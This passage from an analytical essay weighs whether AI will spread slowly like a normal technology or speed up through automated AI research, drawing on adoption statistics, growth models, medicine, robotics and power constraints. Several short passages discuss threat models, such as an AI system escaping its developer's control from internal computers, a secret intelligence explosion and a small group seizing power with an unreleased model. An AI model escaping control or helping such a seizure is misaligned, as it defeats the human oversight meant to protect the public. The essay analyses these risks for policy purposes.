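The evidence so far fits the cautious version fairly well. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that automation would play a gradually larger part in AI development, with no single moment at which self-improvement arrives. The pace at one company has roughly doubled, mostly because AI assists human researchers, which is consistent with that prediction. In September 2025 they said the field was nowhere close to self-improvement. That looks less plausible now that Anthropic has told investors it may soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration, although a doubled pace does not by itself amount to recursive self-improvement.

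They have also begun to watch capabilities more closely than the slogan about deployment would suggest. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system that would show when agents cross the capability thresholds needed for large effects in particular fields. They say that crossing a threshold would not be enough to cause those effects, but would put much more pressure on their claims about the remaining barriers.

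However, a discontinuity may be the wrong thing to watch for. In the example with a fixed delay, research that is four times faster produces no sudden jump. The first effects arrive a little earlier than expected, and later ones follow at four times the old rate. Each would go through product development and adoption in the normal way, but together they could still overwhelm the institutions that have to deal with them.

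## The opposing view that risks change before adoption

Critics of the normal-technology view mostly accept that hospitals, offices and ministries change slowly, but they deny that this protects anyone from the worst risks. The fullest statement of their case is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for rapid change from AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and that people would have to make dangerous and hard-to-reverse decisions at the same pace.

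### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers needed to contribute as much. In March 2025 they estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year, and that the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together these trends let developers run 25 times as many copies each year, while the world's supply of human researchers grows by at most 4 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the first growth rate as 600 times faster than the second, based on annual percentage increases. Measured by doubling time, the gap is closer to eighty-fold, since the AI workforce would double every eleven weeks and the human one every eighteen years.

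This growth has little effect on total research while AI does only a small part of it. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, the total starts to grow at AI's rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably reach that point within two decades and might do so well within one. Some forecasters now expect similar milestones much sooner. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, written after METR's report on Anthropic, puts the chance of a superintelligent system that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half.

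MacAskill and Moorhouse give two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative one, developers can no longer build bigger training runs and AI does not set off a loop of self-improvement. In the aggressive one, training runs keep growing and AI does set off such a loop.

| Growth over ten years | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | None | 1,000 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000 times | 10 million times |
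| Compute for running models | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| AI research effort (the product) | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

More effort does not produce proportionally more progress, so they use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and the exponent of −2.4 for ideas getting harder to find. To make technology advance ten times faster immediately, S has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, S then has to grow by 40 per cent a year, which is another factor of 29 over ten years, making the total increase about 620-fold. Even in the conservative scenario, the increase in research effort is about sixteen thousand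 times as large as that, which in the model yields more than three hundred years of progress.

That margin depends heavily on the equation. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different one, prompted by the economist Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers first do whatever can be done in parallel, and progress then has to wait for experiments that must be run one after another. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises technological growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent, only about thirteen times faster, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear. The conclusion therefore depends more on how much research can run in parallel, which nobody has measured well, than on how fast AI labour grows, which is fairly well measured.

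In another footnote, they also concede to Narayanan and Kapoor that new technology might take time to spread through the economy, and say they are not predicting that average incomes will double within the decade. They are concerned with what they call grand challenges, such as new weapons of mass destruction, a seizure of power by whoever controls the best AI, and the legal status of digital minds, all of which could come before any rise in incomes.

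MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such problems can't all be left to superintelligent advisers, because some will arrive before any trustworthy superintelligence does, and the chance to deal with others will close early. Their best example is an agreement to share power after AGI. While no government knows who will be ahead, each has a reason to sign as insurance against being behind, but once one of them has a commanding lead, it has much less reason to. If that is right, a long delay before AI transforms the economy would not give negotiators more time, because they need to reach an agreement before any government gains such a lead.

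### Harms that need only one user or one laboratory

If a harm does not depend on adoption, the speed of research determines how soon it becomes possible and how quickly similar harms can follow. In the previous section's invented example, cutting research from 4 years to 1 brought the first effects forward only from year 16 to year 13. Suppose instead that one person can cause harm with the new model as soon as the research is finished and the developer releases it. The harm then becomes possible in year 1 instead of year 4, and later harms of the same sort become possible every year instead of every four years.

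Some harms could occur before a model is released. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would do so from the developer's own computers, and a small group inside a company or a government could seize power using a model that nobody else had. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball predicts that the automation of AI research will happen almost entirely out of public view. He compares the public to someone standing by a road as one sports car passes at 200 miles an hour and another at 300. The bystander may not notice the difference, though it is enormous for anyone inside the car. Ball also thinks that faster progress of the familiar kind might matter less than many in the industry believe. But if he is right that the public may not notice the speedup, a government can infer very little about what is happening in the laboratories from the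 public's calm.

Governments should therefore watch different evidence for different risks, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction. Governments can adjust workforce policy once they see people losing jobs. They should base safety and security measures on what models can do and whether those abilities change an existing danger, for instance by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, planners should revisit any assumption that they have a long time, regardless of how widely AI has been adopted.

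These arguments make a strong case that some harms do not require diffusion, but other obstacles could still delay those harms. A would-be attacker may lack materials, skill or a vulnerable target, and it may be hard for a system that escapes its developer to keep running. These delays do not depend on how fast firms reorganise, so we cannot estimate their length from evidence on the electrification of factories.

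### AI that does the work of its own adoption

Critics also doubt that earlier technologies are a good guide to how fast AI will spread. Newman suggests that a capable AI system might itself do the kind of adapting that factory owners had to do for electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor had cited the failed sepsis tool as a reason for hospitals to adopt AI slowly. Scott Alexander, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, replied in 2025 on behalf of the AI 2027 authors that he and a growing number of his colleagues regularly type treatment plans into a language model and ask what they have missed. He considers this a much deeper use of AI than calculating a patient's probability of sepsis, and it spread mostly without any decision by a hospital. Some patients skip the doctor and ask the model themselves.

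The example shows that individuals can adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. It does not show that AI has transformed medicine, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly ask how many hours of work such use affects. But the doctors avoided the hospital's checks along with its delays, which matters most for risk. Hospitals could discover the sepsis tool's failures because they had installed it and could compare its warnings with what happened to patients. No one can make that comparison for thousands of private conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow institutions to catch errors before they spread, but institutions can't do so when people use AI informally.

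*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 blog post, makes a broader objection. Its author grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and reveals little about the technology itself. The author sees AI as the first general-purpose technology to do the thinking, rather than give human minds better tools. On this view, a transformation could be slow and still be unlike any before it.

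The objection to the choice of comparison is fair, but it doesn't give a faster timetable. AI could speed up the work of adoption, such as rewriting old software, training staff or redesigning a process. It would help much less when the delay comes from people not agreeing to a change that needs their approval. In air traffic control, for example, better engineering would not get the parties to sign. The time past technologies took to spread is therefore still a reasonable guide to how long it takes to get permission, though a poor one to how long the work takes.

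Narayanan and Kapoor thought Alexander talked past them in his reply, because each side interprets the other's claims through its own worldview. The two sides have since found more common ground than this suggests. In 2025, Cotra and Narayanan debated in the magazine *Asterisk* whether the outside world puts a speed limit on AI. Later that year, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the AI 2027 authors published a joint list of points of agreement in the same magazine. They expect AI to behave like a normal technology until it reaches strong AGI, and accept that strong AGI would not be normal if it were built and deployed in the near future. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor's agreement on this last point is significant because a secret explosion would happen inside a company before anyone outside had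 adopted the technology.

### Institutions that do not speed up

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem of institutional speed by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. In this scenario, the United States drops the bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. People still think at their normal speed. If their thinking sped up along with everything else, history would take the same course in less time. Instead, it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

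Institutions can have the same trouble on a smaller scale. American regulators met to consider emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the delay may have been partly due to a rule requiring fifteen days' public notice of such meetings.

Suppose a new hazard appears every two years and a legislature takes two years to deal with each one, so it keeps up. If hazards start to appear every year, the legislature will be five behind after a decade. If they appear every six months, it will be fifteen behind. This backlog can build up even if the hazards are no worse than before and there is no intelligence explosion.

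Narayanan and Kapoor also start from the premise that institutions adapt slowly, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Each conclusion is correct for some cases, depending on whether an institution has to act to produce an effect or to prevent it. Slow adaptation delays an effect that requires a hospital to buy a tool, but allows one that a regulator could prevent only by closing a loophole. Much of the disagreement over whether slow diffusion is reassuring comes from one side thinking of cases like the hospital and the other of cases like the regulator.

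The critics overstate their case when they treat the speed of institutions as fixed. A legislature can shorten a fifteen-day notice period, for example. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves want governments to remove rules that make advanced AI needlessly hard to use, and they suggest using AI systems to forecast, check arguments and broker agreements. But they expect human thinking and official timetables to remain the bottleneck even with this help. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came to a similar conclusion. In a passage from September 2026 that Noah Smith quotes in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Amodei wrote that companies must slow their progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

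### Whether intelligence has to wait for experiments

In an open letter to Alexander in the autumn of 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker challenged an assumption behind the whole argument. He wrote that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals to people to machines. He argued that any real intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and is limited by knowledge of the world that it can get only by observing and experimenting.

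Alexander answers the claim about quantity with evidence from the models. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, including skills that nobody specifically trained. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He accepts that models are now better than people at some tasks and worse at others, but expects them to overtake people even at the models' weakest tasks if they keep improving. He compares insisting that intelligence has too many dimensions to compare with denying that a cruise ship is bigger than a person because some people are tall and others are fat.

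Alexander is more convincing on that point. But a common factor in benchmark scores can't show whether an intelligent AI system would have to wait for experiments. Benchmarks mostly contain problems whose answers, unlike the effect of an untried drug, are already known or can be checked by a machine.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow and expensive. But their claim is about average progress across all fields, so large enough gains in mathematics and computer science could amount to a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. They also think abundant AI labour would make experiments more productive. Researchers could reanalyse old data, replace some physical tests with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into designing the remaining tests.

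However, average progress across fields is the wrong measure of any particular danger. A century of progress that came mostly from mathematics would not contain a century's worth of new weapons. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November 2026 that coming models could automate AI research and then greatly speed up research in biology, weapons and economics. These fields differ greatly in how long real-world testing takes. An attacker can test malicious software in seconds on their own machine, while a new weapon has to be built and tried. Pinker's objection is therefore a reason to expect faster AI research to change some risks much sooner than others, but not a general reason to expect all of them to change slowly.

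### What AI researchers say

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The worry that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, which Field and colleagues call adaptation lag, came up in 17 interviews. In 18, the researchers described automated research as amplifying the other risks.

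These proportions are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops on related topics, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who publish on a subject, or whose friends think they have thought deeply about it, are more likely than most to consider it important. The first author developed the themes alone, and Claude sorted the participants' positions on several of the main questions. Field and colleagues sought out people with contrarian views and don't claim to have measured a consensus. A study like this is useful for learning what reasons people give.

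Sixteen of the 25 people interviewed doubted on technical grounds that growth would be explosive. Twenty ranked automated research among the most severe and urgent risks, so at least 11 held both views. For them, the danger of faster research did not depend on an intelligence explosion.

The interviews also bear on whether one laboratory is enough. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that are good at AI research for themselves, and a fifth expected companies to release them. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use.) Those who expected companies to keep the models reasoned that a release would help competitors, and that a company short of computing power could earn more by using it for research than by serving customers. The companies' need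 for revenue, which is a reason to release the models, came up in ten interviews. Both expectations could be right if a company sells a weaker version and keeps the best one, as several participants expected.

Compared with academics, researchers at the companies were more inclined to see a clear path to automated research. They have seen more of the evidence, but they also chose to work there, and some participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Academics told the interviewers that their culture rewards scepticism and that talk of an explosion can damage a career. The difference in how well informed the two groups are therefore doesn't fully explain their disagreement.

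### Noah Smith's case that the explosion is the wrong question

Noah Smith argued in November 2026 that people should spend less time debating whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but he does not think AI is safe. The podcaster Liron Shapira, who interviewed him earlier that year, labels Smith's main disaster scenario "Much Worse Than COVID-19" in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*.

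Smith objects that the answer would change little. If AI can set off an intelligence explosion once it passes some threshold, slowing progress would only postpone it. Halving the pace might move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could arrange one. He also sees no obvious reason why an explosion would be more dangerous than the progress already under way. The leap in mathematics that Patel describes took about three years, and nobody counts it as an intelligence explosion.

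He is too quick to dismiss a few years' delay. A delay from 2032 to 2037 would be long enough for a signed treaty to enter into force, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, so the extra years would be valuable if people used them. But the second half of his argument is persuasive and fits what the interviews suggest. A government's worst problems may arise without an explosion, so a government that waits for proof of one before acting may wait too long.

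Smith describes many thresholds rather than a single explosion. Once a technology is useful enough for a particular job, it becomes worth adopting, and its effect on productivity in that job is very rapid and fairly brief. He cites research that found this pattern in electrification and computerised machinery, and calls the results little local singularities. This is compatible with electricity's slow appearance in national statistics, because factories did not all change at once, even if each could change quickly.

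Thresholds are also why steady progress in the laboratory can produce abrupt changes outside it. If a model's reliability at some job rises gradually from 80 to 95 per cent, nothing may happen until it is high enough for a firm to stop checking every result, and then the firm may hand over the whole job. Faster research would lead models to cross such thresholds sooner and closer together, with or without an explosion. How soon each crossing leads to wider change then depends on how many firms, offices and factories are ready to act on it.

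## How quickly AI is being adopted in firms, institutions and physical work

As of 2026, more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, but American workers report that AI saves them about 2 per cent of their working hours. Both can be true because someone can have access to AI without using it, use it only occasionally, or use it every day without producing more. How fast adoption appears therefore depends on whether one measures access, frequency of use or output.

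### From access to output

Access to AI has spread very quickly. ChatGPT has a free version and runs on any phone. OpenAI counted 400 million weekly users in February 2025, and its head, Sam Altman, announced 1.2 billion on 29 September 2026, according to *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026*, a compilation by the little-known website TechnologyChecker. The count includes anyone who used ChatGPT at least once in the week. When OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in early 2026, it had just over 50 million subscribers, about one for every eighteen users.

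Narayanan and Kapoor warned against such counts in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They criticised a popular chart of how fast ChatGPT reached 100 million users because it compared a free product with Netflix, which charged, and with social networks, which are of little use until one's friends join. They added that ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million, which suggested that it had run out of curious early users. The count has since grown sixfold, so the slowdown did not last. Their main objection still holds, because the number of users doesn't show how long people use a product or what for.

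*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) called the speed of AI adoption unprecedented and noted that 40 per cent of American employees used AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023. The figures come from the polling company Gallup, which counts anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* put the share at 53 per cent in August 2026, but only 32 per cent used AI a few times a week and 16 per cent used it daily. Gallup surveys a random sample of working adults over the web and weights the answers to match the population.

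AI adoption is still shallow, as some people argue, but daily use is growing faster than occasional use. The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job* reported that 4 per cent of employees used AI daily in the spring of 2023 and 10 per cent did in August 2025. In the year to August 2026, the share of employees who used AI at all rose by less than a fifth, while the share who used it every day rose by three fifths.

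Appel and her colleagues report that AI reached in two years the level of use that the internet took about five years to reach. Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists whose work Anthropic cites for this comparison, found in their first surveys that generative AI had spread faster overall than the personal computer or the internet, but only about as fast as the personal computer at work. They counted from each technology's first mass-market product. Firms in 1983 had to buy computers, whereas AI runs on machines that offices already own. Since AI still spread no faster at work, the price of equipment was probably never the main obstacle for offices.

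### What replaced two early statistics

People who argue that adoption is slow often cite two figures that are now out of date. One is the share of work that AI assists. In their slides for the World Bank, Kapoor and Narayanan contrasted the claim that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI with an estimate that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent.

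That estimate came from 2024. It was based on the Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, which now includes questions about AI every quarter. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports newer results. Between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent, and the share of hours saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent. The share of employed adults who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 per cent.

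If users work average hours, dividing the hours saved by the number of users shows that each saved about 5.7 per cent of their time at the start of the period and 5.6 per cent at the end, or a little over two hours in a forty-hour week. The average saving per user barely changed even though models improved greatly over those months, so nearly all of the growth in hours saved came from more people using AI. The average may hide larger gains among experienced users if newcomers use AI lightly. The survey would also miss very large savings, because respondents choose from brackets and the top one is more than four hours, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, so a programmer who saves thirty hours a week would be counted with one who saves five.

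The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports similar results from a different survey. Of workers who had used AI in the past week, 56 per cent thought it had saved them two hours or less.

These are people's own guesses about how long the work would otherwise have taken, and they can be badly wrong. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The trial used the tools of early 2025, so it is poor evidence about today's agents, but it is still a good reason to distrust reported time savings.

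The other old statistic is Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for daily use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. They put it at under 1 per cent, but that was the share of free users. Among Plus subscribers it was 7 per cent, according to remarks by Altman that Willison (2025) quotes. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the shares rose to 7 per cent of free users and 24 per cent of Plus subscribers.

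Free users' use of reasoning models rose at least sevenfold almost overnight because OpenAI added a router that chose a model for them, not because they had learned to pick the better one. OpenAI later withdrew the router from free users, saying they preferred ordinary chat. The Decoder reported that they now have to select a reasoning model by hand again. OpenAI has not published a more recent figure for the share of free users who use reasoning models. The episode is difficult for both sides of the argument to explain. No theory of slow learning predicts that a developer's choice of default would increase advanced use so quickly, but most of the people who got the better model for free did not miss it enough for OpenAI to keep the router.

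| What is counted in the United States | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 21% (spring 2023) | 53% (August 2026) |
| Employees who use it daily | 4% (spring 2023) | 16% (August 2026) |
| Work hours that AI assists | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (spring 2026) |
| Work hours that AI saves | 1.6% (late 2024) | 2.2% (spring 2026) |

### What firms do with it

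Estimates of how many firms have adopted AI differ even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey, 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which surveys executives, found that 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some kind of AI, and 54 per cent at firms that used language models.

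Most of the gap comes from what each survey measures. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of American firms but employ 56 per cent of workers, and they are the heaviest users of AI. Suppose an economy has ninety-nine firms of ten people each and one firm of a thousand, and only a fifth of the large firm's staff use AI, while nobody at the other firms does. Adoption could then be accurately reported as 1 per cent of firms, about half of workers if everyone employed by an adopter is counted, or about a tenth of workers if only those who use AI are counted.

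The Census Bureau's survey gives the best figure for adoption by firms, but results from before and after November 2025 should be compared with care because the question changed. The bureau surveys a rotating sample of 1.2 million businesses and gets about 20,000 replies each fortnight. It used to ask whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and now asks about use in any business function. In manufacturing, reported adoption more than doubled with the new question. Under the new wording, the share of firms using AI was between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and it reached 22 per cent in July, almost exactly what firms had predicted six months earlier. If the share kept growing by half a percentage point a month, most American firms would be using AI in at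 least one business function by the spring of 2031. That would be about eight years after ChatGPT's launch, which is quick by historical standards for this minimal level of adoption.

Within firms, AI use is narrow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed AI questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey of firms between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 57 per cent used it in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it to help people with tasks, and only 2 per cent had cut jobs because of it. Official adoption did not always match use by staff, who used AI in some firms that had not adopted it and did not use it in some that had.

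The effect on companies' results is smaller still. McKinsey's annual survey of companies, *The state of AI in 2026*, found in August that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year before. But only 37 per cent of respondents reported any effect on their company's earnings, about the same as a year earlier. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it had no commercial reason to understate the benefit. Similarly, Gallup found in May that 65 per cent of employees in organisations that had introduced AI thought it had helped their productivity, but only 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work was done.

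Software development shows where gains from AI are lost, because researchers can track the work from coding to download. In work that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared coding activity with software releases and downloads. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may improve products in ways that a count of releases misses. But people still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to want it, and that work evidently did not speed up as much as coding.

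None of this proves that the gains will stay small. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology first spends time and money on retraining people and redesigning work. National statistics record those costs but not the know-how they create, so measured productivity stagnates or falls before it rises. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, which Sarma and colleagues also discuss. But early results can be just as disappointing for a technology that never delivers, so they don't show that larger gains will follow.

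### The comparison with electricity

People on both sides cite electrification, which took decades to spread. Edison opened his Pearl Street station in New York in September 1882. By 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to Paul David, and their share did not pass half until about 1920. Appel and her colleagues note that electricity reached farm households more than thirty years after it reached cities.

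Late 2026 is four years after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which corresponds to 1886 in the history of electricity. Nobody could have predicted electricity's eventual effect from the factories of 1886, and AI's small effect on earnings so far is likewise a poor guide to its eventual effect. Access to AI is far wider than access to electricity was at that point, because AI is delivered over the existing internet, whereas electricity needed its own wires. But we can't infer much from this access about how long firms take to reorganise.

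The surge in productivity that followed electrification is at least as relevant to AI as the delay before it, which accounts usually emphasise. Productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year in the decades before 1919, then by around 5 per cent a year in the 1920s, as firms that had rebuilt their plants around electric motors saw gains at the same time. The slow years were a poor guide to how quickly electricity would change industry in the 1920s. It is reasonable to expect something similar from AI, though electricity is a single case, and other changes of that decade, such as the moving assembly line, contributed to the surge.

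### Medicine as a slow institution

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would obviously read scans better than they did. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, most of them in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the forecast. Demand for radiologists is still growing, and Kapoor and Narayanan observe that nobody seems to have identified anything radiologists do better than AI that would explain it.

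Regulation might also help explain slow adoption. Suppose a hospital wants software to read chest scans and send out reports with no doctor involved. In the United States, the developer needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration, which judges a medical device by the use its maker claims for it. This works well for a program that looks for collapsed lungs, but not for a general model that will answer any medical question, because no trial can cover every use. Approval also applies to a particular version, which is a problem for software that changes every few months. The agency partly addressed this in December 2024 with guidance that lets a manufacturer submit a plan of future changes along with the device and then make those changes without applying again.

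Liability also slows the replacement of doctors by AI. When a radiologist signs a report and misses a tumour, the patient can sue the radiologist, and malpractice insurers know how to price that risk. If no doctor signs, the hospital or the developer has to accept the risk, and until one of them does, a doctor will still have to sign. The same law could later encourage doctors to use AI. Courts judge doctors against what a competent colleague would have done, so once most radiologists check their readings with AI, a radiologist who does not may be at fault.

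The last barrier is state licensing law, which allows only licensed people to diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Better models would not remove this barrier by themselves, but legislatures can change the law. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

These barriers limit AI much less in helping doctors than in replacing them. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which 12 per cent of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this use sensible, since even an unreliable model can catch errors. The figure is old, and Alexander's account of his colleagues suggests it has risen since.

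The Mayo Clinic's hiring has two possible explanations, and one hospital's staffing figures aren't enough to tell which is right. Law and liability may be keeping radiologists in their jobs, in which case reforming a few rules could allow many delayed changes to happen at once. Or AI may have made scans cheaper and quicker to read, so doctors order more of them and the hospital needs more people to deal with the results. In that case, faster AI research would not threaten radiologists' jobs soon, even if the rules changed.

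### Driverless cars, robots and electric power

Adoption is slower still in physical work, and driverless cars are the standard example. In 1995 Carnegie Mellon University's experimental minivan steered itself for 98 per cent of the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while its makers worked the pedals. In 2005 a Stanford car drove 132 miles across the Mojave desert on its own. But members of the public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until October 2020, when Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless service in Phoenix. Developers spent most of the 25 years between the minivan and the taxi service getting cars to handle situations that arise rarely.

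Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, point out that people may also be reluctant to be put at risk while self-driving cars learn from their failures. People have some reason to be reluctant, since in October 2023 a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis a little over a year later.

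Once the service worked, it grew quickly, with rides doubling about every six months. Waymo reported 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and more than 400,000 in February 2026, across six American metropolitan areas. The service is still tiny compared with ordinary driving. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a person at the wheel, about as far as American motorists together drive in twenty minutes. Noahpinion noted in July 2026 that AI had disrupted the work of mathematicians before that of truck drivers, and that long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than it had ten years before.

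General-purpose robots are at an earlier stage. Factory robots mostly repeat one programmed movement behind a fence. About 4.7 million were in operation worldwide in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Robots meant to do many kinds of work have reached the stage of long trials. The company Figure reported in late 2025 that its humanoid robots had spent months loading sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, a single task in an orderly place. When 1X began taking orders for a household robot that autumn, it told buyers that an employee might steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. Language models learned from the internet, but no comparable source of data exists for the forces and movements involved in physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

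Power limits both robots and data centres. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres' electricity use would more than double between 2024 and 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours a year. It also estimated that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in an advanced economy. A rich enough customer can avoid part of the wait. Elon Musk's xAI opened its first large data centre in Memphis in 2024, about four months after starting work on it, partly by bringing in gas turbines on trailers. But manufacturers of turbines and transformers also have long backlogs, so while a few developers can get power sooner this way, a whole economy can't.

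### If robots built the robots

Some people who expect an intelligence explosion reply that physical production could grow explosively too. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, colleagues of MacAskill and Moorhouse at Forethought, argue that this could happen once AI can do all mental work. At first AI would guide human workers through each task, as an expert supervisor might. Davidson and Hadshar think this alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With today's physical technology, the number of robots and factories could double about once a year. Eventually, machines built at the scale of molecules might copy themselves like bacteria, in days or weeks.

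At its 2024 growth rate, the world's stock of industrial robots doubles about every eight years. If it doubled every year, one million robots would become roughly a billion within a decade.

To double its output, a robot factory has to double everything it depends on. Suppose a hypothetical factory could make enough motors and limbs to double its robots in a year, but each robot needs a chip and the supply of chips grows by only 20 per cent a year. The number of robots will then also grow by 20 per cent a year and take nearly four years to double. Engineers could design a robot that needs fewer chips, or robots could build chip plants, but then something else becomes the scarcest input. Mines and power lines are likely candidates, and both need land and permits as well as labour.

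The argument also depends on robots having dexterity that today's robots lack. Davidson and Hadshar can answer that AI able to do all mental work would be the world's best roboticist. That AI could help design a new robot hand, but the hand would still have to grip things thousands of times before anyone knew whether it would wear out. Self-driving cars improved slowly because they also needed real-world testing, although robots could practise in a factory, where a dropped part hurts nobody.

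The need for permission may be a weaker obstacle than it looks, because a single willing government could remove it. The United States has done something similar. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941, and by 1944 the plant was finishing about one aircraft an hour. A government that believed a rival was about to multiply its industrial output might waive permits just as readily. But Willow Run took around three years to reach full production, even with the full backing of a state at war.

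A doubling time of one year is therefore possible but poorly supported as a forecast. Tenfold gains from AI-directed human labour are more plausible in warehouses than in copper mines. The argument does show that physical work need not always be slow to change. An industrial explosion would begin late, after AI had mastered mental work and somebody had built the first capable robots, but it could then move faster than any earlier industrial change. Faster AI research would bring its start forward by shortening the part of the delay caused by missing software, which is probably a large part for robots.

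### Risks that wait for adoption

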